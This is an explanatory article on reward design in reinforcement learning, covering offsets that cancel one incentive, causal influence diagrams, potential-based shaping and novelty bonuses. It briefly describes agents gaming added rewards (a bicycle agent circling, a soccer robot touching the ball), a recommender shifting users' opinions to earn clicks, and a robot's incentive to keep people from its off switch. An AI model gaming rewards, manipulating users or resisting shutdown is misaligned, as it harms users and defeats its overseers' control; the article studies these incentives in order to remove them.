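# Cancelling one incentive in a reward function while keeping the others

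## What does it mean to cancel one incentive and keep the rest?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total large. Designers often like most of what a reward function encourages but dislike one part of it. A recommender system that earns reward for clicks can get them by showing people what they enjoy, but also by changing people's opinions until they click more. A robot that earns reward for finished work may earn more by keeping people away from its off switch. An offset is a change to the reward function meant to cancel the unwanted incentive and leave the others as they were.

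The everyday meaning of "incentive" is too loose for judging whether an offset has worked. Researchers have a formal definition that uses some basic terms from reinforcement learning.

### Rewards, returns and policies

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. One step later, it receives a reward and observes a new state. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the whole environment with a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ and reward r for every state s and action a. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

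One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can, 0 for recharging, and −3 if its battery runs out and somebody has to rescue it.

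The agent's aim is a large return, meaning the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, says that it keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task never ends and favours rewards that come sooner. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. With γ at 0, the agent is myopic, meaning that it considers only the immediate reward.

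A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, possibly with some randomness. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every state. A finite Markov decision process always has at least one optimal policy and may have several. For many parameter values, it is optimal for the can-collecting robot to recharge when its battery is low, although recharging itself earns no reward. Recharging is worthwhile because a charged battery lets the robot collect more cans, and unwanted incentives arise in the same way.

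An optimal agent's behavior depends only on how policies compare, so some changes to a reward function don't affect it. Adding a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends raises the return from every state by c/(1−γ) under every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task that can end, the same kind of change can alter the best policy. For example, a robot that loses 1 for every step before it escapes a maze has a reason to hurry. If we add 2 to the reward for each of those steps, the robot earns 1 for every step it spends inside, so its best policy is never to leave.

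### Two posts

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses content recommendation as a running example. The designers want the system to get clicks by adapting its posts to each user's interests, without using polarising posts that make the user's clicking more predictable.

In an example with invented numbers, the recommender is rewarded for clicks and chooses between two posts. Post A earns 5 from the user's enjoyment and doesn't change their opinions. Post B earns only 4 from enjoyment, but it also shifts the user's opinions in a way that makes them click more over the following days, which adds 3 after discounting. B is therefore optimal, with a total reward of 7, but the designer cares about enjoyment and wanted A.

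Subtracting 3 from both posts' scores leaves them at 2 and 4, so B still wins. Changing payoffs can also leave behaviour the same in games with several players. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) takes the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two prisoners who betray each other serve two years each, and raises that sentence to three. Mutual betrayal remains the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, so the players act as before and each serve an extra year.

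Subtracting 3 from B alone restores the wanted choice, because A then earns 5 and B earns 4. But the designer had to know how much the shift was worth. If it is worth 5 rather than 3, B earns 9 before the penalty and 6 after it, so it beats A again.

Setting a larger penalty to be safe gives other users the wrong post. Suppose the shift is worth 3 and the penalty is 5. A user who enjoys post B at 6 should see B on enjoyment alone, but B scores 6 + 3 − 5 = 4, so the recommender shows A. In general, any gap between the penalty and the true value of the shift gives some users the wrong post, so only an exact penalty works for everyone. The affected users are those whose enjoyment of the two posts differs by less than the gap. If the penalty is too small, they see B when they would have preferred A, and if it is too large, the reverse.

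Another way to score the posts is to ask how many clicks each would bring if the user's opinions stayed at their original value. Then A scores 5 and B scores 4, whether the shift is worth 3, 5 or 500, because the score leaves out the shift's value. The designer no longer has to estimate the penalty, but does have to predict the clicks of a user whose opinions have not moved, which nobody can observe once the real user has seen post B. Everitt and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it on its own.

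### A diagram of what causes what

The last two corrections produce the same scores, 5 and 4, but one is better than the other, and a diagram of the causes helps show why.

A causal influence diagram is a graph of what causes what, with special nodes for the agent's decisions and its rewards. Arrows run from cause to effect, except that an arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides. Arrows never form a loop, and none leave a reward node. By convention, decisions are rectangles, rewards (which this literature calls "utilities") are diamonds, and everything else is a circle. The notation is in current use, for example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

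In the recommender's diagram, a rectangle represents the post it chooses and a diamond represents the clicks. One arrow goes straight from the post to the clicks, because people click on what they enjoy. A second path goes from the post to a circle labelled "influenced opinions", and from there to the clicks. Another circle, "original opinions", has arrows to the influenced opinions and to a model of the user. An arrow goes from that model to the post, because the recommender has some information about the user when it chooses.

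The post affects the reward both directly and through the opinions it influences, and the designer wants to keep only the direct route.

The arrows show which variables depend on which, but not how. A full model adds a function for each node (how the opinions depend on the post, how the clicks depend on both) and some random noise, so many different models can share one graph. The single decision node can represent the choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process, so it is less restrictive than it looks.

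### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it could gain reward by means of influencing that variable. This requires both that the variable matters to the reward and that the agent can affect it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced the concept because an earlier definition left out the second condition. Under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to control its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring it about. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of a Mr Jones who would like to control the weather but cannot, because none of his decisions affect it.

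Formally, write U for the total reward. Write U(X_d) for the total reward if the variable X alone took the value it would have had under a different decision d, while the real decision's other effects stayed in place. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation c with positive probability and some alternative decision d for which

E[U(X_d) | c] ≠ E[U | c],

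where E is the expected value under that optimal policy. In words: let the decision's effect on X change, hold its other effects fixed, and see whether the expected reward moves. The phrase "every optimal policy" is there because, if some best policy can do without influence over X, nothing pushes the agent towards X.

In the two-post example, the optimal choice is B, with a reward of 7. If the opinions alone took the value they would have had under post A, the user would still see B, and their enjoyment of it would still contribute 4. But there would be no shift in opinions, so the total reward would be 4. Because changing the opinions alone changes the reward, there is an incentive on opinions.

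With a penalty of 3 on post B, the optimal choice is A, with a reward of 5. The recommender now behaves as the designer wanted, but it still has an incentive to shift the user's opinions. If the opinions alone took the value they would have had under B, the user would see A and click with shifted opinions, and the reward would be 5 + 3 = 8. The penalty would not apply because the recommender did not show B. If the catalogue also had a post C, with an enjoyment of 3 and the same shift worth 3, C would score 6, and the recommender would drop A for a post that the user enjoys even less than B.

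A more careful designer would subtract 3 whenever opinions shift, rather than penalizing the post itself. Post C then scores 3 and is harmless. This also removes the incentive, but only if the shift adds exactly 3 to the score. If it adds 5, B scores 6 and wins, even though it would score only 4 without its effect on opinions.

| Reward rule (shift worth 3) | Post A | Post B | Best choice | Incentive on opinions |
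|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks as they come | 5 | 7 | B | Yes |
| 3 off both posts | 2 | 4 | B | Yes |
| 3 off post B | 5 | 4 | A | Yes |
| 3 off any shift in opinion | 5 | 4 | A | No, but returns if the 3 is wrong |
| Opinions held at original value | 5 | 4 | A | No, whatever the shift is worth |

### What the graph alone can settle

Only the last row of the table needs no numbers, because of a theorem by Everitt and colleagues. They proved that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one model with that graph contains it.

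Half of the proof is almost immediate. If there is no such path, then either the decision cannot reach X, so a different decision would leave X unchanged, or X cannot reach the reward, so changing X does not affect the reward. In both cases, the two expected values in the definition are equal in every model on the graph.

For the other half, Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, builds a model in which the incentive must appear. The decision is 0 or 1, each later node on the path from the decision through X to the reward copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which earns a reward of 1. If X is instead given the value it would have had under decision 0, that 0 is copied along the path to the reward. The expected reward falls from 1 to 0, so there is an incentive on X.

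If no path exists, the incentive is absent whatever the numbers are, but a path tells the designer only that some model with this graph has the incentive, and the model at hand may not be one of them. In the fourth row of the table, for example, a path still runs from the post through opinions to the reward, and the incentive is absent only because +3 and −3 happen to cancel. Holding opinions at their original value removes this path by removing the arrow from influenced opinions to the reward.

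The recommender never had an incentive to influence the original opinions, since no arrow leads from the post to them. It does have an incentive to influence clicks, and it should keep this one, because that incentive is what makes it look for good posts.

Everitt and colleagues point out three practical limits of the test. It cannot compare the strength of two incentives, it requires someone to know the causal relationships in order to draw the graph, and its diagrams cope poorly with relationships that change over time. If the graph omits an arrow, the test can appear to guarantee that an incentive is absent when it is present.

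Carey adds the more awkward problem that the answer can depend on what we call the agent. In Q-learning, a common method, a program learns to estimate the future reward of each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, the next state of the world lies on a path from decision to reward, so the diagram allows for an incentive to shape that state. But if we treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, its "reward" is the estimate, which depends on the current state and the action, and the effect on the next state becomes a side effect. The diagram no longer shows the incentive, but the physical system is the same, and any harm it does to the next state may be just as finely tuned to its objective. So a diagram that shows no incentive is good evidence only if the boundary around the agent is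 sensible.

### Incentive and influence

An agent can influence something without any incentive to do so. In the earlier example, the user enjoys post B at 6. If opinions are held at their original value for scoring, B wins 6 to 5, so the recommender shows it. The user's opinions then shift, although the shift added nothing to the recommender's reward. Carey uses a separate term, "impact incentive", for cases where every optimal policy moves a variable away from some baseline, whether the movement is useful to the agent or a by-product. The graphical condition is also weaker. The variable and the reward must both be downstream of the decision, but the variable need not be on a path from the decision to the reward.

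Conversely, the recommender can have an incentive to shift opinions and never act on it. This happens when post B's reward is reduced by 3 and there are only two posts to choose from, because post B is the only one that shifts opinions and the penalty outweighs the gain from showing it.

So a designer has to decide whether the problem is the agent trying to change users' opinions or the change itself. In *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) distinguish designs that make an agent try to prevent change from designs under which it does not try to cause change. A designer who worries about manipulation may be content with the second kind, and may even welcome users discovering new interests by themselves. If any drift in opinion would be harmful, whatever its cause, removing the agent's incentive to cause it is not enough.

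### Three kinds of offset and two standards

Researchers have built offsets in three main ways. Potential-based shaping adds rewards that cancel out over time, which provably leaves the best policies unchanged. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes objectives that count only the effects that reach the reward along chosen causal paths. Scoring the two posts with opinions held fixed is a small example. Corrective rewards offset the difference that an event such as a shutdown would make to the agent's expected value, so the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing the event.

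A method for cancelling one incentive must remove that incentive and preserve the wanted behaviour. It is easy to do only one of these. Giving every post a reward of 0 removes the incentive to influence opinions, but it also removes any reason to pick a post that people like. Penalising post B gets the right post on the screen, but the incentive remains and can still affect the choice when post C is available.

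Setting γ to 0 also fails, though less obviously, because it cancels every long-run incentive and not only the one to shift opinions. It works in the two-post example because the extra clicks from shifted opinions arrive only on later days, so a myopic recommender compares 5 with 4. But the can-collecting robot with a γ of 0 would never recharge a low battery, because waiting for a can gives a small immediate reward and going to the charger gives none.

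## Which added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

When a reward is added to help an agent learn, the agent may learn to collect that reward instead of doing the intended task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and drive it to a goal. A beginner almost never reaches a distant goal by chance, so they added a reward for driving towards it, with no penalty for driving away. The agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage from their paper quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned the added reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

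Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, a term from psychology, where B. F. Skinner taught rats to push a lever by first rewarding any movement towards it. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the bicycle's failure on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with the start and goal in opposite corners. They gave the agent a reward of 1 for every step right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal, and no penalty for steps left or up. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent got worse as training went on, because it learned to collect rewards by moving in a loop instead of heading for the goal. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of a soccer robot with a bonus for getting the ball, which stands beside the ball touching it repeatedly and never tries to score.

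In each case the designer wanted to speed up learning without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. An offset of this kind therefore cannot fix a reward function whose best policy is bad.

### The potential-based form

Pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. For the bicycle, this could be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add this to its reward:

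F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with higher potential earns a reward, and moving back incurs a penalty of about the same size. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a term does not change the set of optimal policies. The proof is simplest for a task that never ends, with a discount factor γ below 1 and bounded potentials.

Follow the agent through any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The extra rewards, with their discounts, add up to

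[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The γ²Φ(s₂) terms in the second and third brackets cancel in the same way, and so on. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. As N grows, γᴺ approaches zero, and so does the first term. The extra rewards therefore total −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did.

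Now compare the actions open to the agent in one state. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. With the extra rewards this becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The subtracted number depends on the state but not on the action, so every action in that state loses the same amount, and the best action stays the best by the same margin. Klassen points out that this holds for every policy, not only optimal ones, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. A policy that earns 1 less than the optimum before shaping still earns 1 less afterwards.

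The proof that Klassen's slides set out line by line gets there by a different route. The optimal values Q* satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the value of the best action one step later:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the bracket. The result is

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

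This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The Bellman equation of a discounted problem has only one solution, so Q* − Φ gives the optimal values after shaping.

### A loop with three states

Suppose a rider can be in state 1, 2 or 3. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads to state 3. From state 3, the rider can either go to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the ride, or turn back to state 1. No other move gives a reward, and γ is 0.9.

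A naive designer adds 2 for each move that makes progress, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. A more careful designer gives states 1, 2 and 3 potentials of 0, 2 and 4, and gives the goal a potential of 0. The potential-based rewards are then 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 for the move from 1 to 2, 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 for the move from 2 to 3, and −4 for either move out of state 3. The table gives the return from state 3 for three plans.

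| Reward | Go to the goal | One lap, then the goal | Circle forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 10 | 7.29 | 0 |
| With the naive bonus | 10 | 10.71 | 12.62 |
| With the potential-based term | 6 | 3.29 | −4 |

Under the naive bonus, each lap earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.42, so circling forever earns more than finishing. Every number in the last row is lower than the task reward by 4, the potential of state 3. The rider still earns 1.8 and 1.6 for making progress, but loses 4 for turning back.

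Without discounting, the extra rewards around any loop sum to zero, so the common summary of the theorem, "no loop pays", is exactly right. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that with discounting, single steps around a loop can still earn a positive extra reward. A whole lap can too. If the potentials are changed to −4, −2 and 0, so that they count down the distance to state 3, a lap that starts in state 1 has extra rewards worth 2.2 + 1.8 − 2.916 = 1.084. But a rider who goes straight to the goal from state 1 collects extra rewards worth 4, and one who does a lap first collects 1.084 + 0.729 × 4, which is also 4, so the lap brings part of the total forward without increasing it.

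The γ in the formula matters. Parr notes that people sometimes leave it out in practice and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which equals the correct term plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). Leaving out γ therefore adds a small reward for being in states with a high potential. Suppose the rider can also wait in state 3, and the designer has set the potential there to 20. Without γ, waiting earns 0 and going to the goal earns 10 − 20 = −10, so the rider waits forever. With γ, each step of waiting earns −2, for a total of −20 in the long run, so the rider goes to the goal.

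### Why no other form is always safe

The second half of the theorem states that any added reward F(s, a, s′) that is not potential-based will change the optimal policy for at least one combination of transition probabilities and task reward. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also always leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but that rescales the reward instead of adding to it.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, build the counterexample from three states, following the original proof. In state x, one action leads straight to state z and another leads to state y. From y the agent can only go on to z, where it stays forever. For simplicity, let F pay nothing for staying in z. The detour through y then collects more extra reward than the direct route by

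Δ = F(x, y) + γF(y, z) − F(x, z).

Δ must be nonzero for some x and y, because otherwise F would be potential-based, with Φ(s) = −F(s, z). If Δ is positive, let the direct move from x to z have a task reward of Δ/2 and every other move a task reward of zero. Without F, the direct route is better by Δ/2. Adding F shifts the comparison by Δ in favour of the detour, which is then better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the same construction works with the two routes swapped. For example, if F gives 2 for moving from x to y and nothing otherwise, then Δ is 2 and the direct move has a task reward of 1. The agent takes the detour, giving up the task reward of 1 to collect 2 from F.

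That argument assumes that F depends only on the two states. If F is larger for one action than for another, we can construct a task in which both actions lead to the same state and only the action with the smaller F earns a task reward, equal to half the difference. The agent will then choose the wrong action, because the larger F outweighs the task reward.

The theorem guarantees a counterexample only in some environment, which is constructed for F and may be nothing like the designer's own. In the three-state loop, the naive bonus changes the rider's best behaviour only if it exceeds about 1.58 per step. A bonus of 1 is not potential-based, but it does no harm there because the goal's reward of 10 outweighs it. If the goal were worth 5, the limit would be about 0.79.

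Harutyunyan and colleagues found a milder case in the cart-pole task, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. They gave the agent a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. This agent did much better than the one on the grid, because repeating a loop of rewarded moves can also keep the pole up. But holding the pole perfectly upright, which is optimal in the original task, was no longer optimal because it earned no bonus.

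In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) considered designers who know which moves are impossible but nothing else about the dynamics. On a grid, for instance, a designer might know that the agent cannot jump diagonally or move between squares separated by a wall. They proved that even with this knowledge, potential-based terms are still the only ones that are always safe, provided the environment has "distinguishing actions". An environment has these if, wherever two different next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. The proof uses an analogy with physics, where the energy needed to climb a hill depends on the two end points and not on the path.

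More exact knowledge of the task lets a designer identify more rewards that are safe to add. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) observes that an added reward is harmless if its expected value is the same for every state and action, but checking this requires the transition probabilities. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) characterised all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of one given task, a wider class than potential-based shaping. If a designer uses that wider class with a wrong description of the task, the guarantee fails.

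### What this means for an unwanted incentive

A potential-based term cannot remove an incentive that an optimal agent already has. For example, the recommender from the previous section preferred post B, worth 7, to post A, worth 5, because B shifted the user's opinions, which added 3 in later clicks. Suppose the designer tries to discourage the shift by giving the state "shifted opinions" a potential of −3 and the state "original opinions" a potential of 0, with γ at 0.9.

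On the day the recommender shows post B, it loses 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. On every later day that the opinions stay shifted, it receives −2.7 + 3 = 0.3, and these rewards have a discounted total of 2.7. If the opinions instead drift back the next day, it receives 3 that day, which is also worth 2.7 after discounting. In both cases, the later rewards cancel the penalty, so post B is still worth 7 and the recommender still chooses it.

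Shaping also leaves the result of the formal test for an incentive unchanged. When the variable is part of the state, the real and hypothetical histories start from the same s₀, so shaping changes both total rewards by −Φ(s₀). The difference between their expected values therefore stays the same.

A penalty that no later reward offsets can change the recommender's choice, but it isn't potential-based, so in some environments it will make the best policy worse. In the previous section's example, an oversized penalty kept a user from seeing a post they would have enjoyed more. Penalties can also create new incentives.

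Potential-based shaping is still useful for guiding learning and for cancelling a distortion caused by another added reward. The naive designer of the three-state loop could keep the two bonuses of 2 and add corrections of −0.2 and −0.4 to the moves that make progress and −4 to either move out of state 3. The bonuses and corrections together equal the potential-based term from the table, so the rider goes back to finishing the ride. Researchers have used this principle to correct exploration bonuses. Such corrections restore the behaviour that is optimal under the original task reward, so they don't remove any incentive in that reward that the designer dislikes.

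### When the task ends

The proof discarded γᴺΦ(s_N) because it shrinks to zero in a task that never ends. In a task that ends after N steps, the term remains and depends on where the agent finishes. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but if it starts from a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The first is larger whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

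The remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no extra reward on the last step, but that only moves the problem back a step, because nothing then cancels the potential of the second-to-last state. Without discounting, final states can have a nonzero potential, as long as it is the same for all of them. The rule also applies to training runs that stop at a time limit. The state the agent is in when the run stops counts as final for that run, so its potential must be zero there, though it can keep its usual potential in other runs.

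This also explains why adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends, while adding 2 per step taught the robot in the previous section never to leave a maze. In the endless task, the constant is a potential-based term. With γ at 0.9, giving every state a potential of −20 adds 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2 to each step. In the maze, the exit must have a potential of zero, so keeping the other states at −20 adds 20 to the step that leaves. Adding 2 per step without the 20 for leaving gives the robot a reason to stay.

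### Potentials that change during training

Designers don't always know a good potential in advance, and some methods learn one while the agent trains. Researchers used to think that the agent could not settle on a policy until the potential had settled. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. The terms still cancel if each potential is the one in force when the agent visited the state:

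F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrived in s′. The number added to the agent's reward when it arrives in a state is therefore the same number subtracted when it leaves.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze where the shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 per step and earned 100 at the goal. In one version, every state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered it. In another, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal, so the extra rewards encouraged the agent to move away from it. They ran each version 100 times for 1,000 episodes. The agents learned the 41-step route in both versions, though they took longer to learn it than an agent without shaping.

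Many learning systems store past experience and later retrain on it, which can break the pairing. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the system recomputes the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old potential of the state it left, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee no longer holds. If it recomputes both with the current potential, each update yields a valid shaped problem, but the agent learns from a series of different problems, and the theorem does not cover how well it learns from them.

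### Shaping as a first guess

A Q-learning program updates its estimates of each action's value after every step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such programs. The first receives potential-based rewards. The second does not, but its initial estimates for each state s are higher by Φ(s).

Suppose both programs go through the same experiences. Each correction is proportional to an error, which is the reward plus γ times the best estimate for the next state, minus the current estimate. The first program adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to this error through the reward. The second adds the same amount through its estimates, with γΦ(s′) coming from the next state's estimate and −Φ(s) from the current one. The corrections are therefore equal, and the two sets of estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). Most programs choose actions by comparing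 estimates within one state, where this difference is the same for every action, so two programs that choose this way behave identically.

So a potential acts like a first guess about how good each state is, and experience gradually overwrites it. Devlin and Kudenko showed that this equivalence fails when the potential changes during training, because an initial guess can't include later changes. Bahrpeyma also warns against assuming it holds for neural networks, which don't store a separate estimate for every state.

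### Several agents

When several agents act in the same environment, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Lu and colleagues proved that potential-based terms leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, even if each agent has its own potential. They also proved that any other form of added term changes the equilibria of some game.

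The agents may still end up in a different equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko used a game in which the first agent chooses between a safe option, worth 5, and a gamble. In the gamble, both agents get 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. The game has two equilibria, playing safe and gambling with matching actions. Without shaping, the agents reached this second equilibrium less than 10% of the time. With random potentials they reached it more often, because the extra rewards changed what they tried early in training. They never settled on the outcome worth −10, which is not an equilibrium, even when Devlin and Kudenko gave it much higher potentials than the rest.

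That result depends on how the game ends. In a nearly identical game, Grześ stops play after two moves and lets the final state with the −10 outcome keep a large potential. Both agents then prefer that outcome, which creates a new equilibrium.

### Same optimum, different learning

The theorem compares policies by their returns, so it does not cover how long an agent takes to find a good policy or how it behaves in the meantime. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. Shaping then makes every state's optimal value zero, so a planner that initialises its values to zero starts with the correct ones. Designers do not know the optimal values before solving the task, so they approximate them. In the grid experiments that Klassen describes, each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. The potential was minus a rough estimate of the steps remaining,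 calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

A bad potential can greatly slow learning. Wiewiora notes that when initial estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. Optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time if the environment has no randomness. In theory, adding the same number to every potential does not change the best behaviour in an endless task, but Bahrpeyma reports experiments with deep neural networks in which such a shift made shaping work better.

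In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) train simulated robots on tasks such as opening a drawer, with a reward of 1 for success and nothing before that. A small model that handles both images and text compares pairs of pictures and picks the one closer to the goal. A second model turns those choices into a potential between 0 and 0.9, set to zero in final states. The small model makes mistakes, and if its judgements were used directly as the reward, the robot could learn behaviour that the model wrongly favours. When the judgements are used as a potential, mistakes can slow training but cannot change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko found that the potential sped up learning despite the errors.

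This gap can mislead someone trying to suppress an incentive. In the recommender example, the potential of −3 lowers post B's reward on the first day from 4 to 1.3, against 5 for post A. A recommender that rarely experiments may try B a few times, get a low reward and go on showing A for a long time. The incentive would seem gone to its designer, but the optimal policy is still to show B, so longer training or better exploration could bring the behaviour back.

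## Can a bonus that helps learning be kept from becoming a goal?

Many tasks give an agent no reward until it has done a long series of things right. In DoorKey, a small grid world, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to the far corner, and it gets a reward only for reaching the corner. As with the bicycle in the previous section, a beginner rarely gets that far by chance, so designers add a bonus that comes more often. Some bonuses reward progress, such as picking up the key, and others reward novelty, so that the agent explores. Researchers call the second kind "intrinsic motivation" because it doesn't depend on the task.

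A simple novelty bonus gives the agent α/n on its nth visit to a state, where α sets the bonus's size. Another comes from random network distillation, which trains one neural network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The agent's bonus is the prediction error, which is small for familiar states and large for new ones.

Novelty bonuses can become goals too. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, recall an agent that earned a bonus wherever it predicted badly and became "addicted" to a screen of flashing random images. DoorKey has a duller version of the problem, which Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) describe in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. An agent that is about to reach the goal, for a reward of 1, and has visited its current square n times does better by waiting t steps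 if

1 − γᵗ < α[1/(n+1) + γ/(n+2) + … + γᵗ⁻¹/(n+t)].

The left side is the reward the agent loses by delaying, and the right side is the bonus it gains by waiting. With α at 0.025 and γ at 0.995, the first step of waiting on a square visited once loses 0.005 and gains 0.0125. The agent benefits from waiting for three steps, after which the bonus is too small. With α at 0.005 and γ at 0.99, the first step loses 0.01 and gains 0.0025, so the agent should go straight to the goal.

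### Taking the bonus back at the end

A novelty bonus depends on the agent's whole history, so it doesn't fit the original potential-based form, where the potential is a function of the state. Potential-based intrinsic motivation, the method in the first of these two papers, gets around this by treating the bonus as a loan. The agent receives each bonus F as usual, and on the last step of the episode it pays everything back with interest. If the steps run from 0 to N−1, the new bonus F′ is

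F′ₜ = Fₜ on every step before the last, and

F′ on the last step = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent gets a bonus of 1 on each of the first three steps of a four-step episode. The penalty on the last step is 1.37 + 1.23 + 1.11 = 3.72. Discounted back to the start, the penalty is 2.71, the same as the three bonuses, so they cancel.

The same argument holds from the middle of an episode. Whatever the agent does from step t onwards, the remaining bonuses and deductions add up to minus the total it had accumulated before t. Its next action can't change that total, so the best action is the one that would be best without any bonus. The previous section's rule for tasks that end gave every final state a potential of zero. Here the final potential depends on the history instead, and it cancels the part of the sum that the agent could still influence.

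The proof assumes that episodes end and that the bonus doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. Most novelty bonuses meet the second condition, but "empowerment", a bonus for being in states where the agent's choices have a large effect on the future, does not.

The training program has a record of the bonuses it has given, so it can subtract exactly that amount. This correction therefore doesn't depend on an estimate of what the unwanted incentive is worth, unlike the penalty on the recommender in the first section.

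In practice, if every step gives a small bonus and the last one gives a large penalty, the agent at first learns that ending an episode is bad, and in DoorKey reaching the goal ends the episode. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus from each step so that the final penalty is zero on average.

### Taking it back sooner

Generalised reward matching, from the second paper, lets the designer choose when the agent repays. Let m(t, i) be the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t. Then

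F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ m(t, i) Fᵢ/γᵗ⁻ⁱ, summed over all steps i up to t.

A bonus leaves the best policies unchanged if the total later subtracted from the agent's reward equals the bonus, and none of it is subtracted before the agent receives the bonus. Forbes and colleagues proved that this condition covers every potential-based bonus that preserves the best policies, including those whose potential depends on the whole history.

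They tested several delays in DoorKey on an 8 by 8 grid, where an episode stops after 640 steps. The table gives the results for the setting above in which the agent gains by waiting (α = 0.025, γ = 0.995).

| Bonus | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 634.8 |
| Plain novelty bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | Never | 634.7 |
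| Repaid at the end, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

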